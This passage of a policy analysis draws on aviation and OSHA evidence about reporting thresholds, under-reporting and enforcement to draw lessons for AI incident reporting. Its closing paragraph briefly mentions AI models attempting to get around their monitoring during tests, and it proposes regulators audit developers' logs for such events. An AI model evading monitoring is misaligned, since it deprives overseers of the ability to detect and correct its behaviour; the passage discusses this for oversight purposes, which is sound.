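The FAA tried to make hiding errors less attractive and more difficult. In 2008 it introduced a procedure that let controllers report their own mistakes without risk of penalty (The Washington Times, 2008). In 2009 it removed controllers' names from the mandatory reports. It also installed software near airports that detects when two aircraft get too close. High-altitude control centres had already used this software for years.

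Recorded errors then rose by 53%, from 1,234 in fiscal 2009 to 1,887 in fiscal 2010. Better detection alone can raise a count, as in the earlier example of distress among chatbot users, so the rise does not necessarily mean that flying became more dangerous.

Suppose air traffic controllers make 3,000 errors one year and report 40% of them, which gives 1,200 reports. The next year they make 2,700 errors but report 70% of them because they no longer fear punishment. The number of reports rises to 1,890, even though the number of errors fell by 10%.

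The FAA gave this kind of explanation for the rise. In *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013), auditors at the DOT Office of Inspector General checked it by looking at the high-altitude centres, where automatic detection had not changed, and found that errors had risen there too, by 39%. They also found that 147 of the additional errors were landings in Southern California that the FAA had allowed under a waiver until it revoked the waiver as unsafe. The last two rows of the table follow from the auditors' figures.

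| Facilities | Fiscal 2009 | Fiscal 2010 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,234 | 1,887 | 53% |
| High-altitude centres | 353 | 489 | 39% |
| Facilities near airports | 881 | 1,398 | 59% |
| Facilities near airports, without the reclassified landings | 881 | 1,251 | 42% |

Excluding those landings, errors rose by about as much where detection was new as where it was old. This suggests that controllers were making more mistakes, and that better detection explains less of the increase than the FAA believed. The evidence isn't conclusive, because controllers at the high-altitude centres had also become less afraid of punishment, and the FAA had become stricter about how pilots repeat instructions back. But the rate of category A and B errors, which are harder to overlook, also rose, by 36%.

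Another large increase followed in 2012, when recorded incidents more than doubled, from 1,895 to 4,394. The FAA attributed the increase to its new automatic system, according to Aviation Today (2013). The two totals are probably not comparable, because the auditors describe the 1,895 as controllers' errors, while the 4,394 seem to include every confirmed case of aircraft getting too close, whoever was responsible.

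A fall in the number of reports is just as ambiguous. Reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's voluntary programme for smaller operators fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests better safety and milder weather as possible reasons, but also lower participation.

The FAA wanted a measure that would not get worse when it found more incidents. In 2011 it began to report the number of high-risk events per 1,000 incidents, with a goal of no more than 20. But this measure improves whenever staff record more minor incidents. Mills mentions 41 high-risk events in the first report that used the new data. With 4,394 incidents recorded, that was 9 per 1,000, well within the goal. If staff had recorded only 1,895 incidents, as they had the previous year, the same 41 events would have been 22 per 1,000, and the FAA would have missed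 its goal. High-risk events per million flights would have been a better measure, as long as staff recorded nearly all such events.

The FAA also used a cutoff to define high-risk events, assessing an incident for high risk only if the aircraft kept less than 66% of the required distance apart. If a cockpit warning system prevented a collision while the aircraft were further apart than that, the event might not count, although managers at several facilities thought it should. Annex 13's question about remaining defences handles such cases better than a distance cutoff because it covers what prevented the collision.

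Confidentiality also had drawbacks. About half of the events that controllers reported through the voluntary programme were missing from the FAA's main database, so facility managers did not know about them. Because the mandatory reports did not name controllers, managers also found it harder to help a controller who kept making the same mistake.

### Do near misses predict disasters?

Collecting reports of near misses is most useful if near misses have the same causes as disasters. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, gave the best-known statement of this idea in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). He estimated that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 similar accidents cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Safety managers often draw this as a triangle, with major injuries at the top, and conclude that preventing the less serious accidents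 at the base will also reduce major injuries.

The evidence for these numbers is weak. Heinrich's original records are not available, so nobody can check how he arrived at 300 accidents without injury, the kind employers and insurers have least reason to record. He was also describing similar accidents that happen to the same person, not everything that goes wrong in a factory.

Other data give different ratios. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and less than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Near misses greatly outnumber disasters in these figures, but that alone does not show that preventing near misses prevents disasters.

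A more serious objection is that minor and major accidents often have different causes. Suppose a chemical plant records 290 slips on wet floors in a year and 10 occasions when tank pressure rose too high. If the manager buys everyone better shoes and halves the number of slips, total incidents fall by 48%, but an explosion is as likely as before. If the manager instead repairs the pressure valve and prevents all 10 pressure incidents, the total falls by only 3%, but the plant is much safer.

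The FAA's figures show that the total number of near misses can hide a rise in serious ones. Between fiscal 2010 and 2011, recorded operational errors rose by less than 1%, while serious (category A) errors rose 28%, from 43 to 55. These numbers are small, so some of the change may be chance.

The near miss before the TWA crash was a good warning because it involved the same misunderstanding on the same approach. A single report would have been enough to reveal that misunderstanding, which is another reason for AI incident reports to include the suspected cause. A monthly total of strange chatbot answers would be of little use in estimating the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack.

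### How people interpret a narrow escape

Even a relevant near miss helps only if someone recognises it as a warning. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examines whether American airlines had fewer accidents after earlier accidents and near misses, using data from 1990 to 2007 and a statistical model that accounts for lasting differences between airlines. Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses without a clear sign of serious danger.

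This is observational evidence about rare events, and an airline can change for many reasons at once. But Dillon and Tinsley had already found a plausible explanation in experiments reported in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They asked participants, some of whom worked at NASA, to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission who had made several questionable decisions. In one version the mission succeeded without trouble, in another it was saved by luck, and in a third it failed. The manager's decisions were the same each time, yet people rated the manager much the same after the near miss as after the success, and more harshly after the failure.

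In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a possible dust storm. Those who learned that the rover had survived earlier storms undamaged were more willing to take the risk, even though everyone received the same information about how likely the storm was to damage it.

It can be reasonable to feel somewhat safer after surviving a danger of unknown size. Suppose an engineer thinks that a storm is equally likely to have a 10% or a 40% chance of destroying the rover, so the average risk is 25%. After the rover survives one storm, the engineer should think the lower figure is more likely, with a probability of

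0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

The average risk for the next storm is then 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 40% = 22%, so one lucky escape should lower the estimate only slightly. Participants in the experiment already knew the odds, so they had no reason to lower their estimates after an escape.

These results suggest that organisations are often least likely to notice the near misses they most need to study. People remember when an alarm sounds and a pilot swerves, but when two aircraft happen to miss each other in cloud, the flight looks like any other. Formally asking investigators which defences remained can help, because they have to answer even when nothing seemed to go wrong.

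### Lessons for AI from nine industries

Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They compared the systems by purpose, who reports to whom, what kinds of incident they cover, how close an event must come to harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens afterwards.

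Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems try both to hold companies responsible and to learn from mistakes. Holding companies responsible requires names, penalties and a regulator, but learning works better if people can report without fear. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that governments may need separate systems for AI, with compulsory reports of severe harm and mostly voluntary reports of near misses. Near-miss reporting could also be compulsory, but they find a consensus that people who report their own near misses should not be punished, since nobody was harmed.

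Some evidence also supports compulsory reporting. Research on US state laws that make companies report data breaches to the state attorney general found that these laws reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by about 10%. The details of the reporting threshold mattered. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there failed to report breaches even when the thieves had also stolen the key. States that closed this loophole received 13% fewer complaints about data breaches.

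NASA's system is much less certain to work for AI. The railway regulator copied it, with NASA again as the neutral operator, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some later left. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Unions help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes, but AI developers' staff have almost none. AI harms also appear in many industries, so the person who notices one may be a teacher or a nurse who has never heard of the reporting system.

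A reporting system can benefit from accepting reports from many kinds of people. American pesticide monitoring draws on farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and laboratories, because a chemical can harm people other than those who apply it. Wei and Heim recommend that AI companies give their users a way to report problems. In a European survey, consumers with a faulty product told the shop or service provider 81% of the time but a government agency only 10% of the time.

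But a national regulator can't read every complaint. In several industries, local or company systems collect minor incidents and pass on only those that others could learn from or that suggest a larger danger. This could suit AI well. A developer could log every near miss, and the regulator could require it to report those in which few defences remained or whose cause might affect other companies. The regulator would need to inspect the full log from time to time, because the developer would be deciding which of its own near misses were serious, just as the managers at Dallas/Fort Worth did.

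Wei and Heim warn that companies may deliberately log less if they expect the records to be used against them in court. In one survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept the reports out of lawsuits. But an injured person may need those same records to prove a claim. As a compromise, aviation protects the report but not the underlying facts, so the FAA can still act on a violation it discovers in another way.

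## Workplace injuries: measured effects of reporting and enforcement thresholds

Workplace injuries in the United States are common enough for researchers to measure the effects of thresholds. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) greatly lowered its reporting threshold in 2015. Economists have also compared workplaces above and below two other OSHA cutoffs, one for publicity and one for inspections.

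### From three hospital admissions to one

Until 2015, employers had to notify OSHA only when an incident killed a worker or put at least three in hospital, so they did not have to report an accident that cut off one worker's hand. Since January 2015, they have also had to report any single hospital admission, amputation or lost eye within 24 hours.

The old rule had the same weakness as the single-incident wording in SB 53, because both treat each incident separately. *Year One of OSHA's Severe Injury Reporting Program* (Michaels, 2016) describes a food-processing plant in Georgia that reported three severe injuries in six weeks: a severed finger, a severed hand, and burns and cuts that put someone in hospital. Under the old rule, OSHA would not have learned of any of them. Michaels, who ran the agency at the time, adds that inspectors investigating a death had too often found a history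 of serious injuries at the same workplace.

Employers reported 10,388 severe injuries in the first year, or about 28 a day, including 7,636 hospital admissions and 2,644 amputations. These figures exclude the states that run their own safety programmes.

OSHA's southeastern office soon noticed from the reports that many workers in supermarket delis and restaurants were losing fingertips to food slicers, and it sent safety advice to more than 3,000 locations. Under the old rule, employers would have had to report these injuries only if one accident had put three people in hospital.

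The reports also led inspectors to employers who were hiding hazards. After a staffing agency reported that a worker had lost a finger, one manufacturer tried to conceal a production line. The company closed the interior doors, parked forklifts in front of them, turned off the lights and told the workers to keep quiet.

OSHA could not inspect every workplace that reported an injury, so it inspected about a third and in 62% of cases asked the employer to investigate and propose a remedy. Michaels considers this approach extremely effective. But *OSHA Needs to Improve the Guidance for Its Fatality and Severe Injury Reporting Program* (2018), an audit by the Department of Labor's inspector general, found that in an estimated 87% of employers' investigations, OSHA either had not justified leaving the matter to the employer or had closed the case without enough evidence that the hazard was gone.

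Michaels was confident that the programme had prevented many thousands of injuries. He may be right, but OSHA had no comparable count from before 2015 and no comparison group, so the reports can't show whether severe injuries became less common.

### How many injuries employers leave out

Michaels used workers' compensation claims, among other evidence, to estimate that employers were failing to report "perhaps 50% or more" of severe injuries. The inspector general cites a Massachusetts study that used such claims to identify 120 serious amputations. Employers had reported only 38 of them (32%).

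In the most detailed comparison, *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization* (Reilly, Wang and Rosenman, 2022) matched Michigan employers' reports from 2016 to 2018 with records from the state's 134 hospitals by worker name, employer, date and injury.

| Who reported the hospital admission | Workers |
|---|---|
| Employer and hospital | 611 |
| Employer only | 649 |
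| Hospital only | 1,627 |
| Total | 2,887 |

Employers reported 1,260 of the 2,887 known cases, or 43.6%. The true share is probably lower, because the total omits cases that neither the employer nor the hospital reported. Of the 2,238 workers the hospitals identified, employers had reported only 611, or 27.3%. If employers reported the same share of all cases, the true total would be 1,260/0.273, or roughly 4,600.

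That estimate assumes that hospitals were equally likely to identify a case whether or not the employer had reported it. But hospitals identified most cases through workers' compensation, and an employer that helps with a compensation claim may also be more likely to notify the regulator. If so, the true total would be higher than the estimate. If the researchers missed some matches between records, the true total would be lower.

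Reporting rates also varied by industry and employer size, so the reports give a distorted picture of where injuries happen. Employers reported 65% of the known hospital admissions in manufacturing but only 8% in agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting. Employers with at least 250 staff reported 68%, while those with ten or fewer reported 33%. Employers also sent in 257 reports that the rule did not require, many about heart attacks or road accidents.

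Reporting an injury did not ensure that the employer fixed its cause. Inspectors visited 465 of the workplaces and found the hazard still present in 54% of reported cases and 51% of unreported ones. The comparison is slightly unfair to employers who reported, because they usually had less time to fix the hazard. Inspectors usually visited them within a month of the injury, but visited the others up to six months after it.

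Matched records show that a report is missing, but not why. Reilly and colleagues suggest that employers may not have known the rule, may have overlooked it or may have deliberately ignored it, and that some may have told their insurer and thought that was enough. The low reporting rate among small firms could reflect ignorance of the rule or a belief that nobody would check.

### Injuries that never reach the log

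Many employers must also keep a log of less severe injuries, including any that require medical treatment beyond first aid. They record separately whether the worker missed days, did restricted work or moved to another job.

These logs are often wrong. Reilly and colleagues cite a study in Washington State in which 90% of employers failed to record injuries correctly for a national survey. OSHA inspections of employers' record-keeping between 2009 and 2012 found violations at nearly half of the sites. Workers told the inspectors that the main causes of under-reporting were fear of reprisal and employers' disciplinary programmes.

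Employers cannot record some injuries because workers never report them. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 American studies and found that between 20% and 91% of workers, depending on the study, had not reported an injury or illness to their managers or claimed compensation. The range is wide partly because the studies covered conditions as different as needlestick injuries and back pain. In one study of Michigan workers with work-related pain, those who faced more serious consequences were more likely to claim compensation.

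| Workers with work-related pain | Did not claim compensation |
|---|---|
| All | 68% |
| Those who lost work time | 45% |
| Those who missed more than seven days | 27% |

Minor injuries are therefore the most likely to go unrecorded, even before any legal threshold excludes them. The table also shows that a quarter of the workers with long absences made no claim.

Incentive schemes can also discourage workers from reporting injuries. Suppose an employer pays each of 40 workers $100 for every month in which none of them has a recorded injury. A worker who reports a cut hand loses $100, and so does each of the other 39. Michaels found that some employers had offered prizes of this kind but, after dealing with OSHA, began rewarding workers for removing hazards instead.

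The evidence on such schemes is mixed. A 2013 survey by Lipscomb asked 1,020 apprentice carpenters about injuries. According to Kyung and colleagues, apprentices were less likely to report an injury where employers disciplined injured workers, but more likely to report one where employers rewarded workers for avoiding injuries. The survey compared different workplaces at one time, and employers that offer rewards may also take safety more seriously in other ways. Surveys like this can show why workers don't report injuries, but they can't show whether a manager designed a scheme to discourage reporting, because workers can't see that.

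An employer's motive for assigning light duty can be hard to judge. If a warehouse worker with a sprained wrist spends a week answering the telephone, the employer records restricted work and no days away. This may be good for the worker, who keeps a normal routine and full pay, but it also makes the injury look less serious.

Giving injured workers light duty instead of time off can keep a workplace off a regulator's inspection list without reducing injuries. In 2004, OSHA put a workplace on its main inspection list if, per 100 full-time workers, more than 10 cases involved days away, or more than 15 involved days away, restricted work or a transfer. A factory with 100 full-time workers and 12 cases, all with days away, would be on the list. If it had given three of those workers light duty instead, it would have nine cases with days away and 12 in the wider category, so it would not be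 on the list.

The log would look the same whether the manager wanted to help the workers or to avoid an inspection. An investigator would need other evidence to tell which, such as a doctor's opinion that the worker should have stayed at home or a manager's email about the inspection list. Direct evidence of intent usually comes from individual investigations, as when investigators found the hidden production line or looked into misclassified errors at Dallas/Fort Worth. These cases show that deliberate concealment happens, but not how common it is.

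### What a press release did to nearby workplaces

In May 2009, OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection reached a cutoff, set at $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. OSHA sent the releases, which named the employer and described the violations, to local newspapers and trade publications. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this cutoff in a regression discontinuity study to test whether publicity about one workplace changed safety at others.

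Most of the analysis compares workplaces near an employer whose penalty was just above the cutoff with those near an employer whose penalty was just below it. The main sample contains 9,761 later inspections, over up to three years, of workplaces in the same sector as the penalised employer and within 5 kilometres of it. The original penalties date from October 2009 to November 2012.

OSHA did not follow its own rule consistently. Crossing the cutoff raised the probability of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Inspectors later found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection at workplaces near an employer just above the cutoff. Since only about a quarter of these employers received a press release because of the rule, the effect of each release must have been about four times as large:

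0.40/0.24 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations

The average without a press release was 2.3, so this is a reduction of 73%. The effect was smaller over longer distances.

| Distance from the publicised workplace | Fewer violations per inspection | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 km | 1.68 | 73% |
| Up to 10 km | 0.84 | 37% |
| Up to 25 km | 0.81 | 37% |
| Up to 50 km | 0.66 | 30% |

The 73% figure is imprecise. The standard error that Johnson reports implies a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to an impossible value above 100%. The direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

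An earlier version of the paper, Johnson (2017), includes several checks. The number of penalties did not jump at the cutoff, so neither employers nor inspectors seem to have manipulated the amounts. The effect vanished when Johnson repeated the analysis with false cutoffs. Before 2009, a penalty above $40,000 affected nearby workplaces only in the two regions that already used that figure for press releases.

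Those checks largely address one objection from Edwin Foulke, a former head of OSHA, who said in Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'* that too many other things affect safety to credit a press release. Those other things should be about the same on both sides of the cutoff.

Johnson's best-known result is that a single press release achieved as much as 210 inspections. This figure requires further assumptions. Over three years, OSHA carried out about 311 inspections in the same sector within 50 kilometres of a publicised workplace. A press release reduced violations there by about 30%, while an earlier study found that an inspection reduced later violations at the same workplace by 48%. These rounded numbers give

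311 × 0.30/0.48 ≈ 194 inspections

The 2017 version counted only workplaces within 5 kilometres and put the figure at at least 40. Both versions suggest that publicity takes few resources compared with inspections, but the ratio depends heavily on how far the publicity's influence extends.

The evidence that the publicity also prevented injuries is weaker. In the 2017 version, nearby workplaces had 47% fewer inspections prompted by a death or an accident that hospitalized at least three workers. Such accidents are rare, and the result was barely statistically significant.

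The effect on violations appeared only where unions were strong, and the estimate was almost exactly zero in areas with little union presence. This suggests that employers feared what their workers would do with the information. Johnson did not find that nearby employers concentrated on the violations described in the press release, as they might have if they were trying to guess what OSHA would check next.

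Foulke also objected that OSHA might never issue a press release about an employer with many small violations. The cutoff applied to the total penalty from an inspection, so small violations found on the same visit did add up. But an employer penalized $15,000 in each of three inspections would stay below the $40,000 cutoff every time. OSHA later abandoned the policy under the first Trump administration.

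### What an inspection did to the workplace itself

Johnson also looked at the publicised employers themselves. Later inspections found about 1.4 fewer violations at workplaces just above the cutoff, but the sample included only 468 such inspections. When Johnson left out inspections prompted by complaints, referrals or accidents, the estimate fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant.

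*The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2019) gives better evidence about what happens to a workplace that crosses a threshold. From 1999, OSHA used employers' own injury figures to decide which workplaces to inspect. The study's main cutoff varied over the years and averaged about 14 cases per 100 full-time workers, counting cases that led to days away from work, restricted work or a job transfer.

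The sample contains 154,808 pairs of injury rates from 61,702 workplaces, with the two rates in each pair measured four years apart. For example, a workplace's rate for 2002 is paired with its rate for 2006. OSHA used the 2002 injuries to choose workplaces for inspection between April 2004 and August 2005.

A simple before-and-after comparison would have greatly overstated the effect of the inspections. Among workplaces above the cutoff, the average rate fell from 19.1 to 9.5 cases per 100 workers in four years, although OSHA had inspected only 30% of them. Many of these workplaces had started from an unusually bad year, and injury rates were falling nationally.

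Li and Singleton therefore compared workplaces just above and just below the cutoff. Crossing it raised the probability of an inspection by 22.7 percentage points. Each additional inspection reduced the injury rate by about 1.8 cases per 100 workers, or roughly a fifth, in the first calendar year after the inspection period. They detected no effect one or two years later, though those estimates are imprecise.

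Li and Singleton cite a consistent result from an experiment by Levine, Toffel and Johnson, which found that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4%. The experiment covered 409 workplaces in high-risk Californian industries, and random selection determined which ones the regulator inspected. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because the studies covered different kinds of injury and workplace.

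OSHA also wrote to every employer with a rate above a lower cutoff, usually 7, to warn that its rate was high by national standards. These letters had no measurable effect on injuries. A lower cutoff for a secondary inspection list had no measurable effect either, but this is weak evidence that inspections don't work at that level. The cutoff raised the probability of an inspection by less than four percentage points, so even if each inspection had prevented 1.8 cases, the average rate would have fallen by only about 0.07, too little for the study to detect.

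The main weakness of this evidence is that employers report their own injuries, so a drop in recorded injuries after an inspection could mean that the workplace became safer or that managers recorded less. The total injury rate, which also counts cases that need only medical treatment, did not fall significantly. Li and Singleton suggest that inspections may have made some injuries less severe, so that workers needed treatment but no restricted duties. The figures would look the same if employers had reclassified those injuries.

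Li and Singleton think under-reporting is an unlikely explanation. Employers sent in their figures before OSHA set the cutoffs, and the figures did not bunch just below them. Later inspections found record-keeping violations at only about 0.3% of workplaces on either side of the cutoffs. But OSHA found such violations at close to half of sites when it looked for them specifically, so ordinary inspections may miss most of them. The lack of bunching rules out only precise adjustment to the cutoff, since an employer that didn't know where it would fall could still have left out a few injuries to be safe.

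### Why neither study measures avoidance

Li and Singleton measured how crossing a threshold affects the workplace that crosses it, while Johnson mainly measured the effect on other workplaces. A regulator needs both results because an inspection that helps one workplace for a year may have only a modest benefit, but publicity about it could improve safety at hundreds of others.

Neither study shows how employers behave when they know exactly where a threshold is. OSHA never announced its cutoff for press releases, and it usually set the cutoffs for inspections after employers had reported. Employers therefore could not easily choose which side of a cutoff they were on, which made the comparisons credible.

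When a threshold is public and organizations can easily control which side of it they fall on, the response can be very large. California sets a minimum staffing level for nursing homes with at least 100 beds. Cheng and League (2026) found in *Avoiding Regulation* that the state's nursing homes were 158 times as likely to be just below this threshold as just above it. The rule had little effect on staffing in the homes it covered, and the smaller homes made it harder for patients, especially disadvantaged ones, to find a place.

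An AI developer falls somewhere between these cases. The thresholds in SB 53 are public, but a developer has more control over how it classifies an accident than over how many people the accident injures.

### How far the evidence applies to AI

OSHA received more than 23,000 reports of severe injuries in 28 months, whereas an AI incident with more than 50 casualties may happen once or never. Bunching would be impossible to measure at that threshold. Suppose AI incidents followed the power law described earlier, with a = 1. Of all incidents with at least one casualty, the share with between 40 and 50 would be

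1/40 − 1/50 = 0.5%

A researcher would need about 20,000 incidents that hurt someone to collect 100 in that range and see whether they clustered at 49 and 50. Any government would surely change the law long before that many incidents had occurred.

Johnson's method also relied on news staying fairly local. A builder in Georgia might read about a fine in the next town while one in Maine would not, so employers who hadn't heard about the fine could serve as a comparison group. The few frontier AI developers would all hear about a serious incident at a competitor within hours. If they all became more careful, researchers would have no comparison group for estimating the effect. In California there might be no publicity, because the public can't obtain developers' incident reports.

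Workplace injuries are also easy to count. The amputation of a finger is obvious, its cause is usually clear, and a hospital records it independently of the employer. Without such records, nobody would know that Michigan employers had left out more than half of the known cases. For most harms from AI, the developer holds the best evidence, and no independent list exists to compare with its reports.

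The Michigan figures are still a useful warning, because even employers with at least 250 staff failed to report 32% of the known hospital admissions, although the rule was simple and a hospital stay is hard to overlook. Frontier developers have better lawyers than most of these employers, so they are less likely to be ignorant of the law than to miss an incident or fail to recognise that it qualifies.

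A regulator could learn more from frequent AI events, such as attempts by models to get around their monitoring during tests. It could pick weeks at random from each developer's logs, have outside experts look for such events, and compare their findings with the developer's records. If the experts found 50 events and the developer had recorded 20 of them, the developer's other figures would probably be far too low as well. Sampling every developer's logs would make more sense than inspecting half of the developers and comparing the results with the other half, because there are so few developers.
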